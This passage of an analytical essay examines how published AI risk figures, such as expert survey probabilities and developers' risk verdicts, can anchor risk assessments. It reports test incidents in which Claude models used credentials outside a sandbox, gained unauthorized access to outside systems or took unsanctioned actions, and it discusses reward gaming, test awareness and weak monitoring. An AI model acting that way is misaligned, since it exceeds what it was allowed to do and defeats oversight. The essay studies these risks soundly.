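The confidence intervals show how precisely the survey measured the average, but they can also be used to estimate how much the experts' answers varied. About 120 experts said they knew about dangerous capabilities. For a panel of roughly that size, an interval from 16.9% to 26.4% implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of around 25 percentage points, more than the average of 21.5%. Since nobody can answer below zero, many experts must have answered well under 21.5% and some far above it.

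Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts "diverge sharply" on catastrophic outcomes, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. An average can hide this disagreement. If nine out of ten experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the tenth put it at 50%, the average would be 5.9%. Most experts could therefore think some of these catastrophes are very unlikely, even though the survey found that every risk has at least a 5% chance of causing one.

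Some of the disagreement was about what the question meant. One expert counted casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine as harm from dangerous capabilities, and so thought severe harm had already happened. An expert rating misalignment doubted that AI tools could create their own goals yet. Another asked whether to count all the harm from a biased system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. Vasco Grilo raised a similar problem in a comment on the announcement by Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, wondering how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they barely changed, AI might not have increased the risks.

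### Anchors inside the survey

From the second round on, experts saw their earlier answers filled in, which saved them work. They could also see histograms of the group's answers, other experts' comments, and a language model's summary of those comments.

The pre-filled answer makes it easy for an expert to leave an estimate unchanged, much as last year's rating did for the auditors, although here the number is the expert's own. The histogram is a different kind of anchor, because it pulls the expert towards the group. Suppose an expert gave catastrophe 2% in the first round, saw that the group averaged 20%, and moved to 6%. The weight on the group's answer would be (6 − 2)/(20 − 2), or about 0.22. Some of that weight is justified, because other experts may know things that this one doesn't, but the expert has no measure of how much weight the group's answer deserves.

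The experts' comments show that they paid attention to the feedback. One wrote that they had raised their rating of how responsible developers are for unreliable systems. Another noted that they were keeping their judgment from round 2. A third quoted the summary on misalignment to argue with it. That summary opened with "concerned experts" who predicted substantial to severe harm. It didn't mention those who thought the risk implausible until near the end, so someone who read only the first lines would have got a one-sided picture.

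Saeri and colleagues have made their data public. If the files include each round, researchers can measure how far individual answers moved and whether the spread narrowed, but they would still have trouble explaining why. Answers could converge because experts learned from each other's arguments, came to understand the definitions in the same way, or anchored on the histogram. Experts who kept their answers may have done so out of conviction or reluctance to redo a completed form. To separate these explanations, Saeri and colleagues would have needed to give some randomly chosen experts blank fields or no histogram.

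The researchers did try to avoid anchoring elsewhere. They kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short because a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP to spend on safety, might have become an anchor. They also thought a three-year horizon, instead of a five-year one, would tie experts too closely to current capabilities.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies because the mitigation scenario was vague. The vagueness may also have made experts rely more on their business-as-usual answers. When experts assumed mitigations, the average severity of each of the 24 risks fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. These drops are surprisingly similar for risks as different as fraud, carbon emissions and AI-designed weapons. Saeri and colleagues suggest that mitigations may be more tractable or further along for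 the risks that improved most, or that those risks had more room to fall. Another possibility is that experts started from their business-as-usual answer and lowered it somewhat. An experiment could test this by asking a separate group about each scenario.

The wording of the severity levels mattered too. In an early version, a loss of more than $10 billion counted as catastrophic. Experts who tested the survey objected that this was too low, and estimates already put the yearly damage from cybercrime above it. The researchers raised the cutoff to $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss now fits neither "severe" (up to $10 billion) nor "catastrophic". They warn that small changes in wording could move a risk across the 10% line, which they describe as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. The confidence interval for false information already includes 10%.

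### Much lower numbers from forecasting tournaments

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament on risks to humanity's survival. According to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, 169 people took part between June and October. They were 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and 89 experts. They deliberated individually and in groups over four stages, with incentives for accuracy.

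Saeri and colleagues report that tournaments of this kind gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Their own estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the highest of these and more than 2,000 times the lowest. They note that the tournaments used a stricter definition, with a threshold of around 800 million deaths instead of 1 million. The definitions differ by more than this factor of 800, because the Delphi experts could also count a financial loss of $100 billion, which is about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output.

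A different definition could therefore explain much of the gap, but measuring how much would require asking the same people about both. The groups also differed. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which domain experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did, and they add that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. They do find agreement with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". But the platform question they cite uses yet another threshold, 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, and any probability from about 2% upwards is within a factor of ten of 21.5%.

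The tournament's lower numbers are not necessarily more accurate. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)* reports, in a machine-written summary, that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI progress outcomes that later occurred, compared with 24.6% from domain experts. This doesn't prove that superforecasters also underestimated the risk of catastrophe, but it is a reason not to treat their figures as the correct benchmark.

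Numbers also lose detail when one study cites another. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the tournament estimated roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. That was the domain experts' median, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

### The same people at 5% and at 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up with the same sample, the researchers gave examples of low-probability events and then asked for the estimate as odds, in the form "1 in so many". The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, which is about 750,000 times smaller than 5%.

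The follow-up changed two things at once, so we can't tell whether the odds format or the examples caused the drop. The examples were very low anchors, in the sense used here. Percentages may have pushed the first answers up, because someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely must type a string of zeros after the decimal point. Neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million is clearly what these members of the public believed, but a vendor could have published either as a default score and truthfully credited it to them.

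The effect is probably smaller for experts. A commenter in the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* expected this, and expected it to be smaller still for superforecasters, but pointed out that an effect of six orders of magnitude could shrink considerably and still be large. An effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate by a factor of several hundred.

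The Delphi study's format could have had a milder effect of the same kind. An expert with 100 points to distribute over five boxes would find it natural to work in steps of 5 or 10. Someone who believed the probability was 0.1% would probably enter 0 or 1, and 1 is ten times too high. If most of the experts also put a few points in the top box to avoid ruling anything out, they would add whole percentage points to the average. The format is much better suited to telling 10% from 30% than to telling 0.01% from 0.35%. Asking a random half of the experts for odds instead, without giving any examples, would test for this effect.

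### What a hospital gets when it copies the figure

The probabilities are easy to find and reuse. The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes them and describes its resources as "decision-support tools". Visitors to its results page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, can look up ratings for their own sector or role.

Some accounts of the survey have already dropped the conditions attached to its numbers. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions", but the experts' estimate also covered financial catastrophes in which nobody dies. Airia, a software vendor, told business leaders that the study was the closest thing to "a calibrated expert consensus", but Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarize what experts believe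 and are not calibrated frequencies.

Suppose an official enters 21.5% in the empty likelihood field for "dangerous capabilities" in a hospital's risk register. This would be a mistake even if the experts were exactly right, because their estimate covers the whole world over five years, while the register covers one hospital, usually over one year.

The official could try to convert the five-year figure to a yearly one. If the danger were constant, 21.5% over five years would be 1 − 0.785^(1/5), or about 4.7% a year, which would lower the score on the UK government's scale from 3 to 1. But a constant danger is a poor assumption when AI capabilities are growing, and the yearly figure would still be for the whole world. The hospital can't divide it by the number of hospitals in the world, because a worldwide cyberattack might hit thousands of them at once, including those that use no AI.

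Copying can also make a local risk look too small. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on what large companies disclose, gives the example of a hospital whose model for diagnosing skin cancer is less accurate for darker skin. The Delphi study's name for this risk is "unequal performance". Suppose the hospital sees ten patients a year who have both darker skin and skin cancer, and the model's weakness gives each an additional 15% chance of a missed diagnosis. The chance of at least one such miss in a year is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%.

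An official who looked up unequal performance in the survey would find a probability of catastrophe above 5%. Entering "5%, catastrophic" would make the likelihood far too low and the severity far too high. On the survey's scale, one patient's death from a missed diagnosis counts as "substantial", two levels below the top.

Other numbers in the survey could be mistaken for likelihoods if they were copied into a register. Experts gave health care a median vulnerability of 4 out of 5 for loss of privacy, and that 4 would fit a register that scores likelihood from 1 to 5. But vulnerability in the survey means how exposed the sector is to AI and how much harm it would suffer if something went wrong, not how often things go wrong.

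A less obvious mistake is to treat the average severity of 3.49 for dangerous capabilities as separate from likelihood. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that this score multiplies each severity level from 1 to 5 by its probability and adds up the results. An assessor who entered it as the severity and then multiplied it by 21.5% would therefore count likelihood twice. Very different outlooks can also produce the same score. An even chance of "substantial" and "severe" harm gives 3.5, and so does a 62.5% chance of catastrophe with a 37.5% chance of negligible harm.

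The survey is better suited to helping a hospital decide which risks to examine. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues treat the sector and role ratings as a "baseline expectation" of which risks a company should acknowledge in public. They propose that all large companies report on a few common risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, and add others according to their sector and role, such as fraud for a bank. The survey would then supply a list of risks, and the company would still have to make its own estimates for each. Sector ratings are only a rough guide even for choosing risks, since one hospital may use AI to schedule appointments and another to read scans.

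### Two published answers about misalignment

The insurer's assessor from the earlier examples now has two published figures for misalignment. Misalignment looks like a minor entry in the register if the assessor uses CORTEX's likelihood of 1, but like an emergency if they use the Delphi experts' 17% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual.

The two figures don't contradict each other. CORTEX's 1 comes from ranking past incidents, most of which were far from catastrophic, while the experts were predicting harms that may have no precedent. The definitions also differ. Both cover systems that learn to earn rewards in unintended ways, but the Delphi definition also includes AI systems that seek power or copy themselves.

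The insurer needs to know something else: how likely its own chatbots are to, say, close unresolved complaints because closing complaints earns them a reward. Suppose that the assessor's tests and logs point to a 6% chance of a serious incident of this kind in the next year. An assessor who has seen only the scorecard might read its 1 as "rare" and take that to mean about 1%. One who has seen only the survey would have 17% in mind. If both give the published number a weight of 0.36, as people did with the wheel of fortune, their estimates come out as follows:

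with the scorecard: 0.36 × 1% + 0.64 × 6% = 4.2%

with the survey: 0.36 × 17% + 0.64 × 6% = 10.0%

The second estimate is more than twice the first, although both assessors have the same evidence about the same chatbots. On the UK government's scale, the first estimate scores 1 and the second scores 2, so the risk score doubles for any given impact. Nearly all of the published numbers' influence on these estimates is unwarranted, because neither number measures the chance of an incident at this insurer.

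An assessor who chose a value between the two numbers because it felt balanced would be averaging a rank with the probability of a different event. Agreement between the two would also mean little. If the assessor converted the survey's 17% to a yearly figure, again assuming a constant danger, the result would be about 3.7%, which scores 1 on the UK scale, and the survey and the scorecard would appear to confirm each other.

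Having two defaults also lets people in an organization choose the number that supports what they already want. A manager who wants to launch can cite the incident record, and one who wants a bigger safety budget can cite the experts. Both sources are respectable, so a reviewer who checked only the citation would find nothing wrong.

The survey is more relevant to a company that builds frontier models, since its products could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe on the scale the experts had in mind. But the 17% covers all AI systems worldwide until 2030, so a developer assessing one model would need to estimate how much of that danger the model adds, given its abilities and safeguards. The experts were not asked to divide the total among individual systems.

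## Developers' verdicts on their own frontier models

The Delphi experts considered all the world's AI systems when they judged the danger of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. But an insurer choosing a model needs a rating of that particular model. For a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), the developer's own verdict is often the only rating that customers, insurers and regulators can find.

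Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes levels of risk, such as "very low" or "low", while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes levels of capability, such as "High" or "Critical". Both kinds of rating would fit in a risk register, even though they measure different things.

### What "low" and "High" refer to

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic aimed to judge how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their capabilities and safeguards. A "low" rating therefore describes the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and it covers only a few threats. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

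OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model's capability before considering safeguards. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to what OpenAI defines as severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new routes. The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it requires them during development too.

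Anthropic's "low" describes residual risk, while OpenAI's "High" describes capability, which is closer to inherent risk. A model with High capability can still pose a low risk once its safeguards are working, so a buyer who compared the two ratings might conclude without good grounds that OpenAI's model was more dangerous.

OpenAI's verdict on Astra, a model it was still developing, was more alarming. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The table compares the announcement with Anthropic's misalignment rating from the same month.

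| | Anthropic on misalignment | OpenAI on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Low" risk | "Cannot rule out" Critical capability |
| Harm | A catastrophe caused by a misaligned model | Cyberattacks on well-defended systems with little or no human help |
| Deployment | Use inside Anthropic and by customers, with safeguards | None yet |
| Date | Models up to July 15, published August 14 | Tests from the days before August 7 |
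| Evidence | Earlier models, training methods, tests and monitoring | Preliminary internal tests and expert assessments |

Neither verdict covers the insurer's risk of leaking customer records. A model could pose almost no risk of catastrophe and still leak records from one chatbot in ten every year. Anthropic's rating also largely concerns the company's internal use of its models, which it considers more likely to cause catastrophic harm than customers' use. The models it assessed include one, Model 2, that it doesn't plan to release.

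A missing rating isn't evidence that a risk is low either. For example, OpenAI handles the risk of political persuasion outside its framework, so an assessor won't find a capability level for it there.

### The evidence behind "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the company's first misalignment rating, judging the risk from the models deployed in summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating was still "very low" in February 2026. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

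The August rating rests on a chain of claims, including that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this claim with four narrower arguments, two concluding that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely".

Whether four weaker conclusions add up to a stronger one depends on how much they overlap. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If the arguments are independent and the starting odds are even, multiplying the odds gives 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25, or about 0.018, which is a probability of 1.8%. If all four reflect the same underlying evidence, the answer stays near 20%. (These numbers are invented, and Anthropic may combine its arguments differently.)

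One of the four arguments is that earlier Anthropic models seem not to have had this problem. This default from older systems deserves some weight, but how much depends on how closely the new model resembles them, as with the insurer's 2% default. Anthropic acknowledges as one limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

Tests of the new model itself would be better evidence, but models are starting to solve nearly everything in them, and a test can't show how capable a model is once that happens. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" with less conviction than before because its best task-based tests had saturated in this way.

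METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had the same difficulty with Claude Mythos 5 in June. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. It still concluded, based partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. This approach is reasonable, but it relies on judgment, and in laboratory experiments, anchors had more influence on people who knew less about the answer.

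Ratings also depend on safeguards that may not work as the developer believes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Anthropic published its February ratings during this period, so anyone who copied its biological weapons rating also adopted its mistaken assumption about the filters.

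### METR's review of the misalignment rating

On October 20, METR published an outside review of the August rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with "low" as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

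They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Doubts about detection reduce how much anyone can learn from a verdict of "low". Suppose a regulator starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the true risk is higher than low. Suppose also that Anthropic's methods give "low" 95% of the time when the risk really is low. If they would also give "low" 60% of the time when the risk is higher, the verdict reduces the regulator's 20% to

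0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.12/0.88, or about 14%.

The regulator sees the same verdict of "low" in both cases, but if the developers would miss a higher risk only 10% of the time, that verdict would reduce the probability of a higher risk to about 3%.

METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the model couldn't do much damage, so the rating is weak evidence about the risk from a more capable successor. A rating based on well-tested safeguards might carry over better, if the safeguards also worked on the new model.

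Jurkovic and colleagues called the review "relatively lightweight". It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A customer who knew only that Anthropic and METR both said "low" would miss that disagreement.

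### Whether a stated verdict can anchor its reviewer

Jurkovic and colleagues' job was to assess a conclusion Anthropic had already stated. In Pike and colleagues' experiment, the auditors who saw the client's profit figure first were in a similar position, so a stated verdict could plausibly influence a reviewer of AI risk.

METR's agreement with Anthropic's "low" rating doesn't show anchoring, because a reviewer who had never seen the rating would also reach "low" if the evidence supports it.

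METR's record makes simple copying unlikely. METR (2026) had earlier found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its February verdict that the risk from automated research was "very low". METR would probably have disagreed with the verdict on the report's evidence alone, but further evidence led it to agree. In March, METR (2026) had also disputed the strength of Anthropic's reasoning about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and questioned how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were.

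But a reviewer can criticize an argument and still be influenced by its conclusion, just as the Allegheny screeners could override a score that had influenced them. In both its May and October reviews, METR agreed with the verdict but found the argument for it weak. The published reviews fit two explanations: METR may have had other good evidence, or its reviewers may have started from "low" and so looked harder for reasons why the risk might be low, as selective accessibility theory predicts.

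The rating scale makes anchoring even harder to detect. If a reviewer's own estimate were twice Anthropic's, both might still call the risk "low". Researchers could test for anchoring by giving the same evidence to several review teams, telling some that the developer's verdict was "very low" and others that it was "moderate", and comparing their conclusions. None of METR's reviews was such an experiment.

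Even a reviewer immune to anchoring may provide little independent confirmation, because the developer usually supplies the evidence. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, has been able to request external reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. This addresses reviewers' independence from management, but they still read Anthropic's verdict before reaching their own.

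Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude's agreement would be weak support for the rating, because language models shift their ratings towards scores they have seen. It is also odd to ask a model to review an assessment of models like itself.

### How quickly a rating goes out of date

A developer's verdict can be old by the time outsiders have checked it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available to selected organizations in April. The October review came more than three months after the cutoff date for the August rating.

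Anthropic argued that its "very low" rating would also apply to future models within a stated scope, as METR noted in its review of the 2025 pilot report. This avoids repeating the whole assessment for every small update, but someone has to check that each new model is within the scope.

New evidence can also emerge about an old model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed the fourth in that first search and found it only in August. That incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January, before Anthropic published its February ratings.

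Test results can change sharply between versions of a model. In one of Anthropic's tests, models worked in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep them away from other systems. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, the figure was 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An assessor who reused the 39% figure for Mythos 5.2 would overstate its rate by a factor of more than 12.

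Choosing Claude Opus 5.5 as the predecessor, rather than the model with the most similar name, would have avoided most of the error. Opus 5.5 had a rate of 3.3% on the same test, almost the same as Mythos 5.2's.

Anthropic nevertheless rated the high-stakes risk from Mythos 5.2 as "low", the same word it used in August, when Mythos 5 was one of the main models it assessed. The rating could stay the same because it depends on much more than one test, but a customer who tracked only the rating would not have seen any change.

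These percentages don't measure how likely a model is to misbehave at a customer's office. Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose, and Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict. Rates also vary between tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). The model had internet access, and the safeguards that come with generally released models were off.

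Unsafe actions in the sandbox test became rarer, but hacking ability increased. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit software flaws. On that measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend when it appeared in April 2026. The UK AISI found it a step up from earlier models. It could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in controlled tests when told to and given network access, whereas the best models two years earlier could barely do beginners' tasks.

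A jump like this makes older ratings too low even if the assessor allows for normal progress. If an assessor in April took a rating of a typical model from six months earlier and raised it by six months of normal improvement, the result would still be about seven months behind Mythos Preview. Without that adjustment, it would be about 13 months behind. Epoch AI later found that GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the earlier trend.

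OpenAI's models improved quickly in 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A risk assessment that still used the August score in November would have relied on a figure little more than a third of the latest one. But a model with triple the test score won't necessarily cause three times as many successful attacks.

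### When an old rating is too low and when it is too high

An old rating can be wrong in either direction because several things determine the risk. A simple version is

expected harm = chance of an unsafe action × share that safeguards miss × harm from each one missed

Suppose the insurer uses an AI agent that has a 1% chance of doing something unsafe in a year. Safeguards miss half of these actions, and each missed action costs $100,000, so the expected loss is $500 a year. A new model is 12.5 times less likely to act unsafely, which lowers the chance to 0.08%. But it is also more capable and has access to more systems, so a missed action now costs $2 million. The expected loss rises to $800 a year, even though the test result that got the most attention improved.

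The table lists the main reasons why a carried-over rating might be wrong, assuming that everything else stays the same.

| Change since the rating | Old rating is probably | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model is better at something dangerous | Too low | Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws |
| The model acts unsafely less often | Too high | Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandbox |
| The developer finds that a safeguard had a gap | Too low | The missing bioweapon filters |
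| The developer or customer adds effective safeguards | Too high | A model that now needs approval to send payments |
| The customer gives the model more access | Too low | A chatbot that can now look up accounts |
| Better tests rule out a danger that the developer had assumed | Too high | A "cannot rule out" rating that the developer later withdraws |

The first row probably matters most for new frontier risks. Models have been getting more capable, sometimes faster than the trend, so a default score based on older models will tend to understate harms that those models couldn't cause. Scores based on incident counts tend to understate them too.

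A model's willingness to act unsafely follows no such steady trend. Training can make a new model behave worse than the last one or much better, as it seems to have done for Mythos 5.2. Assessors will therefore overstate some risks if they add a safety margin to every old rating, and understate others if they expect each version to be safer. They can't correct a single overall rating, such as "low", for these changes unless the developer explains which of them the rating depends on.

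### The developers' case for publishing verdicts

Developers have good reason to publish verdicts even though people may misuse them. Developers know the most about their models, and without a published rating many customers would have to guess. A public verdict also gives outsiders something definite to dispute. For example, METR could criticize Anthropic's reasoning because Anthropic had written it down.

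*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a broader argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He describes a "race to the top," in which a leading company can raise standards for the whole industry by showing that it is possible to build AI responsibly. If one developer publishes long risk reports, its competitors may find it harder to publish nothing.

The reports can also embarrass the company that writes them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz defends periodic reports despite earlier doubts, because they disclose much that Anthropic could have kept to itself. One example is the eleven-month gap in the filters, which an organization that only wanted a flattering rating would have had little reason to mention.

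This supports publishing evidence more than it supports publishing a one-word conclusion. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months. She argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgment. Readers who see only the verdict can't tell whether it is worth 50 system-years or 2, in the terms of the insurer's 2% default.

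Publishing the evidence has drawbacks as well. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, since publishing such information could increase the risk under review. But without the evidence, readers must take much of METR's judgment on trust, as well as Anthropic's. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

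### The case for rating high when unsure

According to OpenAI's announcement about Astra, its test results had not established that the model had Critical capability, but they were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule it out. OpenAI responded to this uncertainty by tightening security and pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios reported that OpenAI was already planning in late 2025 as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

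A precautionary rating makes sense when missing a danger is much worse than guarding against one that turns out not to exist. Let *p* be the probability that a model is Critical, *L* the loss from treating a Critical model as safe, and *C* the cost of treating a safe model as Critical. Precaution is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If omitting needed controls is 50 times as bad as applying unneeded ones, the stricter controls are justified when the chance that they are needed exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. OpenAI could therefore have been 95% confident that Astra was not Critical and still have been right to apply them.

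Precaution is especially useful for new models because developers can act before they finish testing. It also counteracts the tendency of older ratings to understate new capabilities. But unnecessary controls delay useful work, including work on defending against attacks, and if developers rate every new model High, customers can no longer use the rating to tell models apart.

A precautionary rating, like a worst-case value in CVSS, also becomes misleading when somebody treats it as an estimate. If the insurer's assessor shortened OpenAI's verdict to "Critical" in the register, the next assessor would see what looked like a finding about Astra and would not know that the probability behind it might have been 5%. If OpenAI later concluded that the model falls short of Critical, the register would overstate its capability until somebody checked.

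## Ways of asking that reduce the pull of a default

Most organizations can't change the scores a developer or vendor publishes, but they can decide when their assessors see those scores and what other questions the form includes. Some of the methods below come from experiments on anchoring and others from expert elicitation, which collects expert judgments by a fixed procedure. Almost none of the evidence for them comes from people rating an AI risk with a published score in view.

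### Estimating before seeing the default

The simplest change is to have assessors write down an estimate before the form shows them the default. This works against anchoring, because they haven't seen the number yet, and against the default effect, because the field starts empty. The best evidence comes from the auditors who estimated a client's profit before seeing the reported figure and were much more likely to identify the error later.

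Assessors then see the default and can revise their estimate. If the organization keeps both answers, it can calculate the weight each assessor gave the default, which it can't do with a pre-filled form. An assessor at the insurance company who privately wrote 10%, saw the default of 2% and changed the answer to 6% would have given the default a weight of (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or 0.5.

However, the private estimate can become an anchor too. In psychology experiments on advice, which often use this same sequence of answer, advice and second answer, people tend to stay closer to their first answer than they should. This tendency helps when the default is bad, but it may lead the assessor to give a good default too little weight. An independent first estimate is also hard to get when the default is well known, since the assessor may already have read that a developer rates its model's risk as "low".

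### Arguing against the default

Selective accessibility theory predicts that asking people why an anchor might be wrong will weaken its effect. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this on 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter brought in a ten-year-old Opel, asked each expert what it was worth, and suggested that it should sell for about either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The experimenter also told half of the experts that a friend thought the suggested price was too low (if it was 2,800) or too high (if it was 5,000), and asked them for arguments against it.

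| | Average estimate after 2,800 marks | Average estimate after 5,000 marks | Gap | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterarguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 | 0.47 |
| Counterarguments first | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 | 0.16 |

The question removed two-thirds of the gap, and the difference was statistically significant (*p* < 0.04). But the experts who gave counterarguments had also heard the friend's opinion, which was a hint in the same direction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the hint from the effect of thinking of reasons.

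The second experiment left out the friend, and the improvement did not clearly reappear. Thirty-one students estimated the chances of two political events after considering a supposedly random figure of 20% or 80%. Some first listed three arguments that an event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none. Arguments for an event raised the estimates and arguments against it lowered them, whichever figure the students had seen. Listing arguments didn't significantly change the gap between the estimates of students who saw 20% and those who saw 80%.

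The results also suggest that people can overcorrect. Students who argued against the high anchor ended up 0.26 standard deviations below the average answer, and students who argued against the low anchor ended up 0.12 above it. With about ten students in each group, this could be chance, but Mussweiler and colleagues also warn that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment.

An assessor who lists three reasons why a leak is more likely than 2% will probably enter a higher number, whether or not 2% was too low. A fairer form would ask for reasons in both directions, but it would take longer to fill in and would probably correct a bad default less strongly. The experts also found it harder to argue against a price they thought reasonable, giving an average of 1.33 arguments against the low price and 2.67 against the high one. An assessor who knows little about a new model may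 have the same trouble arguing against any default.

### Asking for the lowest and highest values first

Asking assessors for the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess makes them think about evidence on both sides. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) recommends this order because people who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it and choose limits too close to it.

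For the probability of a single event, they ask for the lowest value, the highest value and the best guess. For quantities, such as the number of attacks in a year, they also ask how sure the expert is that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. If an expert answers "70%" for ten quantities, the true value should lie within the range for about seven of them.

Hemming and colleagues cite research by Speirs-Bridge and others in which the four-question format reduced overconfidence (ranges that are too narrow). The format may not reduce the influence of a published number, though, because an assessor who has already seen "2%" could build the whole range around it and answer "1% to 4%, best guess 2%".

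The format is more promising when combined with a private first estimate, because assessors can then check the default against their own range. If an assessor's range was 5% to 25% and the default is 2%, either the default doesn't fit the system or the assessor has missed something. This takes three or four answers for each risk instead of one, or at least 120 for a register of forty risks.

### The IDEA protocol, step by step

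The IDEA method ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") combines private estimates, ranges and discussion. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for better decisions about biosecurity, such as keeping out foreign pests.

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers. The experts compare their evidence and find out whether they understood the question in the same way. They don't have to agree.
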